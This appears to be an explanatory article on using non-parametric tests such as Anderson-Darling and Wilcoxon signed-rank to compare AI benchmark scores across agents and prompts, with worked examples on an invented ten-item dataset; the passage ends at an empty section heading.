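# Non-parametric tests for comparing AI evaluation scores across prompts and agents

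## Evaluation scores, paired comparisons and significance tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers score AI systems. Each system gets one score per item. Researchers use the scores to compare conditions: two models, two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools), or two prompt templates (wordings of the instructions around the same items). One condition almost always has the higher average, but a different set of items, or a second run on the same ones, would have given somewhat different averages. A statistical test helps to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

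Familiar tests such as the t-test assume that the data follow a normal distribution (a symmetric bell curve). Non-parametric tests don't assume a particular distribution, and many of them replace the scores with their ranks. A common routine for AI evaluations is to check the scores for normality with the Anderson-Darling test, compare pairs of conditions with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compare larger groups of conditions with Dunn's procedure, and use a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. How well this works depends on the shape of the score distribution and, even more, on whether the conditions were tested on the same items.

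### Kinds of score

Benchmark scores mostly take one of three forms. A pass/fail score is 1 or 0. A bounded continuous score can fall anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, such as the share of a task's checks that an agent's work passes. A rubric score is a whole number, usually from 1 to 5, that a person or a language-model judge gives to an answer. Pass/fail is the most common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, and 81.3% scored at least some items by exact match with a reference answer. 20.9% gave partial credit for near matches, 17.1% used language-model judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Some scores fall between these types, such as the three ordered grades (incorrect, partially correct and correct) in the documentation of vitals, an evaluation package for R from tidyverse.

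Scores like these are rarely normally distributed, according to Arawjo's (2026) *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which tests statistical methods on simulated and real AI evaluation data. A normal distribution has one peak and tails that thin out evenly on both sides. Pass/fail scores cannot have this shape because they take only two values, and bounded scores cannot extend past the ends of their scale. Most scores fall at the bottom of the scale when the items are too hard and at the top when they are too easy. Refusals can add many exact zeros, and in one of Arawjo's simulated benchmarks 70% of the scores are zero. Rubric scores can split into two clusters when raters either love or hate an answer.

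Real grades show the same shapes. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), four language models graded exam answers, and each model's grades peaked at 90% and again at 0%. One of them, GLM, gave 425 grades of 90%, 319 zeros and only 173 grades around 50% in one variant of the set-up. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found that rubric totals for student essays clustered near the top of the scale. Claude's averaged 29.14 out of 30 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.57, although the overall departure from normality was only mild to moderate. The models in both studies were giving grades rather than being graded, but many benchmarks now get their scores from this kind of judge.

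### What a significance test reports

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that agents A and B would have the same average score over all the items that the benchmark might have contained. The researcher then calculates a test statistic, a single number that measures how far the data are from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true.

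Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize that last condition in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small p-value may arise because the agents differ, or because the researcher ran many comparisons and presented the one that looked best. Non-parametric tests have the same problem, because they too assume random sampling or randomization.

People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland and colleagues explain that this is wrong because the p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true. The p-value also does not measure the size of a difference. In the American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) point out that a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and a large effect can produce an unimpressive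 one if the sample is small. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found such errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

To turn a p-value into a decision, a researcher fixes a significance level, written α, before seeing the data. The convention is 0.05. If the p-value falls below α, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant. This can go wrong in two ways:

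- A **Type I error** is a false positive: declaring a difference where there is none. If the null hypothesis and the other assumptions hold, a single test makes this error with probability α. Several tests together give more chances for at least one false positive, which is why researchers adjust p-values when they make many comparisons.
- A **Type II error** is a miss: failing to detect a difference that exists. Power is the probability of avoiding this error, and it depends on how big the true difference is.

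Lowering α makes false positives rarer, but it also makes misses more common unless the researcher adds items. The number of items needed can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which scores range from 0 to 1, the true difference is 0.03, and the item-by-item differences have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1/9. Detecting that difference with 80% power at α = 0.05 takes about 969 items.

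### Paired and separate samples

Researchers can compare evaluation scores using separate samples, where each condition has its own items, or a paired comparison, where all conditions answer the same items and the researcher takes the difference on each one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the distinction with the example of one student who scored 50% on this year's exam and another who scored 60% on last year's. The second student may know more, or last year's exam may have been easier. If both had taken the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty could not explain the gap.

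The arithmetic is simple if one thinks of a score as a sum of three parts: how easy the item is, how able the agent is, and leftover noise. Subtracting A's score from B's on the same item cancels the first part, because it is the same for both. In terms of variances,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two agents' scores rise and fall together. With separate samples the covariance is zero, and both variances count in full. With shared items, both agents tend to do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones, so the covariance is positive and the last term removes much of the variation. The vitals documentation gives the same formula and warns that an analysis that ignores the covariance loses power. In practice agents do not find exactly the same items hard, so the cancellation is only partial.

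By the formula, pairing halves the variance when the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Miller gives a reduction of only a third for such a case, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this looks like a slip, because the stated inputs, two variances of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24, give 1/12. With that value, the power example needs about 727 items instead of 969. Wang's measurements on more than 100,000 pairs of models also suggest that pairing roughly halves the variance, since Var(A − B) is about as large as Var(A) alone on many benchmarks. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired one. Averaging several answers per item as well lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points, because much of the remaining noise comes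 from models answering the same question differently each time.

Pairing helps most when items vary a lot in difficulty, and they often do. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of 118 rules. If a model had the same chance of success on every question, the standard deviation of its accuracy across rules would be about 0.07. The actual standard deviation averaged 0.222 across 30 models, about three times as large. On average, 18.8% of rules had accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%, and 31.2% had accuracy between 40% and 60%. These averages fit a wide spread at least as well as two clusters, although the paper calls the distribution strongly bimodal.

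### Three agents on ten items

The worked examples from here on all use one invented dataset. It has only ten items so that a reader can follow the arithmetic by hand. Three agents answer the same items, and each answer has a score from 0 to 100.

| Item | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35 | 19 | 30 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 | 26 | 3 |
| 3 | 23 | 28 | 36 | 5 |
| 4 | 33 | 41 | 44 | 8 |
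| 5 | 42 | 46 | 57 | 4 |
| 6 | 51 | 58 | 68 | 7 |
| 7 | 60 | 69 | 81 | 9 |
| 8 | 70 | 76 | 77 | 6 |
| 9 | 80 | 78 | 85 | −2 |
| 10 | 90 | 89 | 94 | −1 |
| Mean | 46.8 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 6.9 |
| Standard deviation | 28.48 | 23.95 | 26.32 | 8.88 |

Average scores vary far more across items than across agents. The hardest item averages 19 over the three agents and the easiest averages 91, a range of 72 points. The agents' averages span 12 points.

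The standard parametric test for A against B is the paired t-test. It uses only the last column and divides the mean difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number:

t = 6.9 / (8.88 / √10) = 6.9 / 2.81 = 2.46

The researcher compares this value with a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, whose shape depends on the degrees of freedom. For a paired test, the degrees of freedom equal the number of differences minus one, here 9. The p-value is about 0.036, so the difference is significant at α = 0.05 but not at 0.01. The estimate is also rough. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that the test would not reject at 0.05, runs from about 0.6 to 13.2 points.

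Treating the same twenty scores as two separate samples gives a very different result. The variances of A and B are 811.3 and 573.8, which sum to 1385.1. Subtracting twice their covariance of 653.2 leaves 78.8, the variance of the differences, so pairing removes 94% of the variance. Without pairing, the standard error is 11.77 instead of 2.81, t is 0.59 and the p-value is above 0.5, and an analyst would find no evidence of a difference between A and B.

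The paired t-test assumes that the differences come from a normal distribution, but the raw scores can have any shape. Item 1 makes that assumption doubtful, because B leads by 30 points there while the other nine differences lie between −2 and 9. Without item 1, B's average lead would fall from 6.9 to 4.3 points, yet t would rise to 3.41 and the p-value would fall to about 0.009. B's best result weakens the evidence for B because it increases the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean. On a large benchmark, one odd item matters much less. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is close to normal whatever the shape of the scores, provided their variance is finite. Miller relies on this to justify t-test-like methods for evaluations with many questions, but ten items are too few to count on it.

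### How often benchmark papers report statistics

Most benchmark papers contain no significance test. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them and found that 16.0%, or about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Arawjo cites this figure as the share of papers that report any statistics. Papers with only error bars counted, so the share that ran a significance test may well be lower.

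Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose and coded the final 445. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement across all the questions was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so 16.0% is best read as about 16%. The review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

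The figure also does not show how many published differences are real. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures that repeats the figure, cautions that the missing statistics do not mean every reported difference is noise. Without them, though, readers cannot tell which differences are noise. Even when papers give error bars, they may be too narrow. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

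## Checking normality with the Anderson-Darling test

The Anderson-Darling test measures how far a set of values departs from a normal distribution. Researchers usually run it before the main comparison and use a t-test unless it detects a departure, in which case they use a non-parametric test. The paired t-test for agents A and B gave p = 0.036, but one of the ten items was far from the rest, so the normality check could change which test a researcher reports.

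### Which values have to be normal

The normality check for a paired t-test applies to the differences, and the raw scores can mislead. In the ten-item dataset, both agents' raw scores pass the Anderson-Darling test easily (p > 0.9 for A and p ≈ 0.8 for B) because each agent's scores are spread fairly evenly over the scale, but the differences fail it (p ≈ 0.008). Raw scores can also fail when the differences pass. If a benchmark has a cluster of easy items and a cluster of hard ones, each agent's scores have two peaks, but subtraction removes much of the effect of difficulty, so the differences may have only one peak.

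With enough items, even the differences don't have to be normal, because of the central limit theorem. Strongly skewed differences, or a few extreme ones, require more items.

### How the statistic works

The test compares two curves. The first is the empirical distribution function, Fₙ(x), which is the share of the data at or below x and steps up by 1/n at each value. The second is F(x), the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the data.

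For the ten differences, the staircase reaches 0.9 at a difference of 9, because nine of the ten values are 9 or less, and stays there until 30. The normal curve rises from 0.59 at 9 to 0.995 at 30, so the staircase is well above the curve at first and then below it. Squaring the gap keeps the positive and negative gaps from cancelling out.

Anderson and Darling (1952), in *Asymptotic Theory of Certain "Goodness of Fit" Criteria Based on Stochastic Processes*, studied a family of statistics that average this squared gap over the whole curve, with a weight that the researcher can choose. The version that carries their name uses the weight 1/[F(1 − F)]:

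A² = n ∫ [Fₙ(x) − F(x)]² / (F(x)[1 − F(x)]) dF(x)

The weight is 4 in the middle of the curve, where F = 0.5, and about 101 where F is 0.01 or 0.99. Without it the tails would hardly count, because both curves must approach 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the gap there is always small. If the data come from F, the staircase varies around it by chance with variance F(1 − F)/n. Dividing the squared gap by that variance makes its expected size the same in the middle and in the tails.

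Nobody has to calculate the integral. The researcher sorts the values from smallest to largest, subtracts the mean from each and divides by the standard deviation to get z₁ to zₙ, and looks up Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The integral then becomes a sum:

A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1)[ln Φ(zᵢ) + ln(1 − Φ(zₙ₊₁₋ᵢ))]

*Anderson-Darling test for normality*, Gross's documentation for a widely used R function, gives this formula. The function requires more than seven values.

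Large values of A² are evidence against normality, but the threshold depends on whether the researcher specified the mean and standard deviation before seeing the data or estimated them from it. If both were specified beforehand, the 5% threshold is 2.492 and the 1% threshold is 3.857. Usually both are estimated, which brings the normal curve closer to the data and tends to make A² smaller, so the thresholds drop to 0.752 and 1.035. *Asymptotic Results for Goodness-of-Fit Statistics with Unknown Parameters* (Stephens, 1976) derives such thresholds for an unknown mean, an unknown variance or both. They hold for large samples, so for smaller ones the researcher first multiplies A² by (1 + 0.75/n + 2.25/n²). This adds almost 10% when n is 10 and less than 1% when n is 100.

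### The test on ten differences

The differences B − A have a mean of 6.9 and a standard deviation of 8.88. The table shows each step of the sum. The fifth column uses the differences in reverse order, from the largest in the first row to the smallest in the last.

| i | Difference | z | Φ(zᵢ) | 1 − Φ(z₁₁₋ᵢ) | (2i − 1) × sum of the two logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1.00 | 0.158 | 0.005 | −7.22 |
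| 2 | −1 | −0.89 | 0.187 | 0.406 | −7.74 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.44 | 0.330 | 0.451 | −9.53 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.33 | 0.372 | 0.496 | −11.84 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.21 | 0.415 | 0.540 | −13.45 |
| 6 | 6 | −0.10 | 0.460 | 0.585 | −14.45 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.504 | 0.628 | −14.94 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.549 | 0.670 | −15.00 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.24 | 0.594 | 0.813 | −12.38 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.60 | 0.995 | 0.842 | −3.35 |

The last column adds up to −109.90, so

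A² = −10 + 109.90/10 = 0.990

and the corrected value is 0.990 × 1.0975 = 1.086. This is above both 0.752 and 1.035, so the test rejects normality at the 5% and the 1% level. For an actual p-value, Perktold (2011), in *Source code for statsmodels.stats._adnorm*, a module of a Python statistics library, uses a set of fitted formulas. The one for this range is exp(1.2937 − 5.709a + 0.0186a²), where a is the corrected statistic, and it gives about 0.008. Someone who used the thresholds for a mean and standard deviation known in advance would compare 1.086 with 2.492 and wrongly conclude that the differences look normal.

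Item 1 causes the whole result. It raises the standard deviation from 3.8 to 8.9, so the other nine values fall closer to the middle of the fitted curve. Seven of the ten differences have z between −0.44 and 0.24, where a normal curve would put between two and three. Without item 1, the corrected statistic is 0.33 and the p-value is about 0.5, so the remaining nine differences give no reason to doubt normality.

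### Shapiro-Wilk and the rule of 50

The main alternative is the Shapiro-Wilk test. Its statistic, W, measures how well the sorted data match the values expected from a sorted normal sample of the same size. StatsRef's *shapiro wilk* compares W to a squared correlation. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and low values are evidence against normality. Its example uses the weights of eleven men, with a median of 162 and one man at 236, and gets W = 0.79 and p = 0.007. The ten differences have a similar shape, with one value far above the rest, and give W of about 0.75 and p of about 0.004, so both tests lead to the same decision here.

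A common rule is to use Shapiro-Wilk for samples under 50 and another test for larger ones. *Avaliação da normalidade dos dados em estudos clínicos e experimentais*, a guide for clinical researchers, gives a version of this rule, preferring Shapiro-Wilk in small samples and saying that Anderson-Darling performs well in samples above 50. The cutoff comes from the original 1965 version of Shapiro-Wilk, which was restricted to samples of less than 50, as *Power comparisons of Shapiro-Wilk, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Lilliefors and Anderson-Darling tests* (Razali and Yap, 2011) explains. The statistician Patrick Royston extended the test to 2,000 values in 1982 and to 5,000 in 1995, so the restriction no longer applies to most benchmarks.

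Razali and Yap also measured how often each test detects non-normal data. They drew 10,000 samples of each size from 14 non-normal distributions, with sample sizes from 10 to 2,000. The table shows some of their results at the 5% level, with Shapiro-Wilk first in each cell and Anderson-Darling second.

| True distribution | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
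| Uniform (flat) | 9% / 8% | 39% / 30% | 74% / 58% | 99.7% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| Gamma, moderately skewed | 14% / 13% | 44% / 38% | 69% / 59% | 96% / 89% | 100% / 100% |
| Chi-squared, more skewed | 24% / 22% | 75% / 66% | 95% / 89% | 100% / 99.7% | 100% / 100% |
| t with 7 degrees of freedom | 9% / 9% | 17% / 14% | 22% / 18% | 37% / 28% | 99% / 98% |

When they ranked four tests over all 14 distributions, Shapiro-Wilk came first and Anderson-Darling second at every sample size. So the first half of the rule is right, but the study doesn't support the second half. For samples larger than 50, Shapiro-Wilk is still at least as good as Anderson-Darling, and against the t-distribution it is clearly better even at n = 500 (90% against 81%). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which some guides recommend for larger samples, came last in the ranking. It uses only the largest gap between the two curves.

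Anderson-Darling is still a reasonable choice. It never performs much worse than Shapiro-Wilk, and it isn't limited to 5,000 values. Benchmark scores often contain many identical values, and Shapiro-Wilk works poorly on such data, according to *Normality Tests* (Yang et al., 2021). But heavy ties also cause problems for Anderson-Darling, because it assumes a continuous distribution.

### A plan for comparing coding agents

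The whole analysis in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) depends on the result of the Anderson-Darling test. The paper is a registered report, so the researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. They plan to take software problems that human developers fixed before 2021 and give them to AI coding agents built on three models (GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5). They will then compare the agents' fixes with the developers', checking whether the agents change the right parts of the code and how much technical debt (design flaws that make later work more expensive) they add.

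For every question, Coppola and colleagues plan to first test whether the data are normal at α = 0.05. They choose the Anderson-Darling test because their sample is large, and they cite the rule that Shapiro-Wilk suits samples under 50. If the test rejects normality, they will compare three or more conditions with the Friedman test, which ranks the conditions within each item, and pairs of conditions with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Otherwise, they will use the parametric counterparts, repeated-measures analysis of variance and paired t-tests.

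One strength of the plan is that both branches use tests for paired data, so the analysis keeps the pairing whatever the normality check finds. The researchers also wrote down the rule before they had any results that might have influenced their choice.

The normality check will probably have little effect on which tests are used. The candidate set has 628,000 issues, so even a small sample would contain hundreds or thousands. Many of the measures are counts of code smells and rule violations, or accuracy scores that cannot go above 1. At that sample size, they will almost certainly fail a normality test, which in practice means using Friedman and Wilcoxon. The plan also checks the distributions of the measures, although the paired t-test assumes that the differences between paired values are normal.

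One part of the study could have a much smaller sample. To see whether debt builds up faster in agent-written code, the researchers will estimate a growth rate for the human version and the agent version of each project, which gives one pair per project. The dataset covers 450 projects, but they may have to use only some of them. If few remain, the Anderson-Darling test might or might not reject normality, and it would then matter that the plan describes testing the growth rates rather than the difference within each pair.

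### Too weak for small samples, too strict for large ones

Razali and Yap's results also support the most common objection to normality tests, which is that small samples mostly pass, while large ones fail because of deviations that do not affect a parametric test. With ten items, when the t-test depends most on normal differences, Anderson-Darling detects the more skewed distribution in their table only 22% of the time. With 1,000 items, it rejects a t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom 98% of the time, although that distribution is a symmetric bell with slightly heavy tails, and a t-test on 1,000 such differences would work well. *Normality Tests for Statistical Analysis*, a guide for non-statisticians, describes the same pattern.

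The ten differences show why sample size has this effect. Without item 1, the remaining nine pass with p of about 0.5. If a larger benchmark produced ninety differences, ten at each of those nine values, the staircase would have the same shape. But A² multiplies the squared gap by n, so the corrected statistic would be about 3.3 instead of 0.33, and the p-value would be less than one in a million. Yet the t-test would be more trustworthy with ninety items than with nine.

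A weak test can still catch gross problems, as this one did with item 1, and a single extreme item is the kind of problem that does the most damage to a small comparison. A rejection is therefore worth taking seriously when n is small, but a pass isn't informative, because a sample of ten can pass when the underlying distribution is badly skewed.

With a large sample, the Anderson-Darling test can reject normality even when the departure is too small to disturb the t-test. A stricter threshold such as 0.01 only delays the problem, because the test will eventually reject normality for any fixed departure as the sample grows. Researchers need to know whether the departure is large enough to matter, and a p-value does not measure that.

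### Scores that can never be normal

Differences between pass/fail or rubric scores are still discrete, so they are not normal. The difference between two pass/fail scores can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the difference between two rubric scores from 1 to 5 can take only nine values. The usual thresholds for A² assume a continuous distribution. Choulakian, Lockhart and Stephens developed versions of the statistic for discrete data, which have their own tables.

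Rounding alone does not always change the test's result. The ten differences in the example are whole numbers, but the test can hardly detect rounding in so few values. With many items, or only a few possible scores, the test is certain to reject normality.

In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) asked GPT-4o to solve the HumanEval problems in five prompt formats, ten times each. The score for a problem was the share of its ten solutions that passed all the tests. Across the five formats, 74% of these scores were 10 out of 10 and 7.4% were 0 out of 10, so the pass rates were clearly not normal even without a formal test. The researchers ran Shapiro-Wilk on every measure, and every result was highly significant.

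The check also drew attention away from a more important choice, whether to use a paired test. After finding that the data were not normal, the researchers compared the formats with the Kruskal-Wallis and Mann-Whitney tests, which are non-parametric but treat the conditions as independent samples. The comparison was paired, because all five formats contained the same 164 problems. A normality test cannot detect pairing, because its result depends on the distribution of the scores and not on which problems they came from.

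### When the check chooses the main test

Using a normality test to choose the next test on the same data can also distort the second test's error rate. Whether a sample passes the normality test depends partly on chance, and neither the samples that pass nor those that fail are typical of the population. If the true distribution has a long right tail, for example, a sample will look normal mainly when it happens to contain few values from that tail. The t-test is then run only on these unusual samples, and its error rate may be far from 5%.

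Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, measured this effect. They simulated two separate samples of equal size, with 10 to 50 values each, and no true difference between the groups. A Shapiro-Wilk test chose between the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test. For data from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, and 30 values per group:

- Without any check, the t-test gave false positives 4.7% of the time.
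- Among the pairs of samples that both passed the check at the 5% level, the t-test gave false positives 15.3% of the time.
- When the researchers instead pooled the two groups' deviations from their own means and checked them together, the rate among those that passed was 61.1%.

The distortion can also affect the non-parametric branch. With flat distributions, ten values per group and a very strict normality check, the Mann-Whitney test gave false positives 23.3% of the time. Such a strict check rarely rejects normality on this data, and when it does, usually only one of the two samples looks extreme. The difference between that sample and the other then produces a false positive in the Mann-Whitney test.

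These numbers look alarming, but the same simulations also contain the best defence of the procedure. The overall error rate is an average of the two branches, weighted by how often each one occurs:

P(false positive) = P(false positive | pass) × P(pass) + P(false positive | fail) × P(fail)

The branches with bad error rates are rarely reached. Hardly any pairs of 30-value exponential samples pass the check, so the 15.3% error rate barely affects the overall rate. The two-step procedure as a whole gave false positives between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time across every distribution, sample size and level of strictness that Rochon and colleagues tried. They conclude that checking first is formally incorrect but did little harm in the cases they examined, and that it is at worst unnecessary.

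The two-step procedure can still reduce power. In one of their scenarios, two exponential distributions had different averages and each group had 30 values. The t-test alone detected the difference 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the two-step procedure. The procedure did worse because it nearly always rejected normality and switched to the Mann-Whitney test, which had less power there. The Mann-Whitney test can have more power for other kinds of non-normal data, so failing a normality check does not by itself mean that the t-test is the worse choice.

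The reassuring result applies to separate samples, while most AI evaluations are paired. A paired t-test is a one-sample t-test on the differences, and Rochon and colleagues report earlier simulations of the one-sample test by Schucany and Ng. With exponential data, the error rate among samples that passed the normality check was again far above the nominal level, and it grew with sample size. Those simulations did not measure the overall error rate, which might be worse than for separate samples. When two equally large groups come from the same skewed distribution, the difference between their averages is equally likely to fall in either direction, which helps the t-test. This symmetry is missing when the paired differences between two agents are skewed, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is also less reliable in that case.

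### Changing a planned test after the check

For example, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a pattern known from people. People use base rates in their own judgments, such as when they estimate that a doctor is more likely to be a man, but they condemn someone else who reasons the same way. The researchers had committed to paired and independent t-tests in advance by preregistering them.

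The answers barely varied. In the first study, each model gave 420 responses, and in 99% to 100% of trials it put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly 0%. For one question order, all 210 of Claude's final estimates were exactly 100%. Shapiro-Wilk rejected normality in every condition with p < 0.001, and Vitali and Banaji switched to the Wilcoxon signed-rank and Mann-Whitney tests. They disclosed the change and also ran the original t-tests, which led to the same outcomes in that study.

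Reporting both is good practice because it shows readers that the conclusion did not depend on the switch. The normality test added little, though. The main problem was that some conditions had no variation, which was clear from the raw responses. A t-test divides by the standard error, so it is undefined when the standard error is zero.

Changing tests sometimes helps with constant data. In the second study, Claude rated a person who used base rates as 1 out of 7 for both fairness and justness in all 840 responses. The signed-rank test against the scale's midpoint can still be calculated, although Vitali and Banaji call it undefined in this case. The p-value is extremely small because all the ratings lie the same distance below the midpoint of 4, but the test is hardly needed to show that they are below it.

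### Deciding before the data arrive

Researchers can instead choose the main test based on what they know before the evaluation, without checking normality first. Rochon and colleagues cite the advice that "support for the assumption of normality must come from extra-data sources", such as earlier trials or pilot studies. If the t-test seems doubtful, they recommend using a non-parametric test from the start.

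This is easier for AI evaluations than for clinical trials. The number of items is fixed, and the researcher knows whether the conditions will share them, which settles whether the test should be paired. The grading method determines whether scores will be pass/fail, a few rubric levels or something closer to continuous. Older models have often run on the same benchmark, so their item-by-item differences can show how skewed the new differences are likely to be. A small pilot would have shown Vitali and Banaji that the models gave nearly identical answers every time.

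A paired t-test is usually justified on a benchmark with a thousand items and no enormous outliers. A rank-based test is preferable when there are only ten or twenty items and one agent may occasionally fail completely. The researcher can name one main test in the plan and report the other beside it. If they lead to different conclusions, the planned test remains the main result, but the finding is fragile. Running both and reporting whichever gives the smaller p-value would raise the false-positive rate.

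A normality check can still help find odd items. Razali and Yap recommend combining formal tests with graphs, and the most useful graph is the normal quantile-quantile plot, which plots the sorted data against the values expected from a normal sample. In a normal sample with the mean and standard deviation of the ten differences, the largest value would average about 20.6 and the second largest about 15.8. The actual values are 30 and 9. Item 1 therefore stands out on the plot, and the researcher can check the transcripts to see why A scored only 5 there. A may have misunderstood the task, or a tool may have crashed. If a tool crashed, the remedy is to rerun the item for both agents, since no statistical test can correct a faulty score.

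## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two agents on the same items

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the score differences between two agents by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same agent. Frank Wilcoxon published it in 1945. It is the usual non-parametric alternative to the paired t-test. For agents A and B it gives p = 0.0098, compared with 0.036 from the t-test.

### From differences to ranks

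The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract A's score from B's on every item.
2. Set aside any differences of exactly zero. (Some versions of the test keep them for the ranking.)
3. Rank the remaining differences by absolute value, starting with 1 for the smallest. Differences of equal size share the average of the ranks they would occupy.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get W+, and the ranks of the negative ones to get W−.

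The ten differences contain no zeros and no ties:

| Item | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference B − A | −1 | −2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 30 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Agent A won only two items, and by the two smallest margins, so W− = 1 + 2 = 3 and W+ = 52. The two sums always add up to n(n + 1)/2, which is 55 here. If neither agent had an advantage, each sum would average 27.5.

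### Counting sign patterns

Under the null hypothesis, a difference of any given size is equally likely to favour A or B, so the researcher can keep the ten sizes fixed and treat each sign as a coin flip. Ten flips have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and the p-value is the share of them that are at least as extreme as the observed result.

Only five patterns give a W− of 3 or less:

- no negative differences (W− = 0)
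- only rank 1 negative (W− = 1)
- only rank 2 negative (W− = 2)
- only rank 3 negative (W− = 3)
- ranks 1 and 2 negative (W− = 3)

Five mirror-image patterns favour A just as strongly, so the two-sided p-value is 10/1,024 = 0.0098.

Listing every pattern soon becomes impossible, because 50 items have about 10¹⁵ of them. Software counts them with a recursion instead. If cₙ(w) is the number of patterns of n signs in which W− equals w, then

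cₙ(w) = cₙ₋₁(w) + cₙ₋₁(w − n)

The first term counts the patterns in which rank n is positive, so the other ranks must supply all of w. The second counts those in which rank n is negative, so the others must supply the remaining w − n.

The coin flips also have to be independent, which fails when several rows are rewordings of the same item.

### When software settings change the verdict

For large samples, a normal approximation can replace the exact count. Rank i adds either i or 0 to W−, with equal probability, so its contribution has mean i/2 and variance i²/4. Summing over all ranks gives a mean of n(n + 1)/4 and a variance of n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. With ten items these are 27.5 and 96.25, so

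z = (3 − 27.5) / √96.25 = −2.50

and the p-value is 0.0125. Some programs also apply a continuity correction, which moves W− half a unit towards the mean because the real statistic moves in steps. That gives 0.0144.

At α = 0.05, all three p-values lead to the same decision. At α = 0.01, the difference between A and B is significant with the exact method but not with either approximation. The exact value is the right one here, since the approximations only save computing time.

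Current software gets this example right by default. SciPy, the Python scientific computing library, calculates exact p-values for up to 50 pairs. If the data contain ties or zeros, it goes through every sign pattern for up to 13 pairs and uses the approximation, without a continuity correction, for larger samples. The R Project's manual page, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, describes exact p-values for fewer than 50 values, with or without ties, and a continuity correction when R uses the approximation.

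Older versions behave differently. An earlier SciPy manual page describes only the normal approximation and suggests more than 20 pairs. In R, a single tie used to trigger the approximation, according to a manual passage quoted by Wolfgang (2021) in the mailing-list thread *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*. A paper that uses a strict threshold on a small benchmark should therefore name the method and the software version.

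Changing one score by a single point can move even the exact p-value across a significance threshold. Suppose A had scored 81 instead of 80 on item 9. The difference there would be −3, tied in size with B's 3-point lead on item 2, and both would get rank 2.5. W− would be 3.5, six patterns would be at least that extreme, and the p-value would be 12/1,024 = 0.0117, so the result would no longer be significant at the 0.01 level.

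Rounding error can break ties between differences that should be equal. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so 0.9 − 0.8 and 0.4 − 0.3 may differ in the seventeenth decimal place and get different ranks. In an example with four pairs, SciPy gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5625 from the raw subtraction and 0.5 after rounding. Rounding the differences before the test avoids the problem.

### Why the p-value is smaller than the t-test's

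B's 30-point lead on item 1 counts only as rank 10. It would get the same rank if it were 10 points or 10,000.

Removing item 1 lowers the t-test's p-value, because that outlier inflates the standard deviation. The removal raises the signed-rank p-value from 0.0098 to 10/512 = 0.0195, because B has one fewer win.

The sign test ignores the sizes of the differences altogether. It uses only the fact that B won eight items out of ten, so its p-value is the probability of a split at least that uneven from fair coin flips, which is 112/1,024 = 0.109. The signed-rank test gives a much smaller p-value with the same signs because A's two wins were the two smallest differences.

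### The smallest p-value a benchmark can reach

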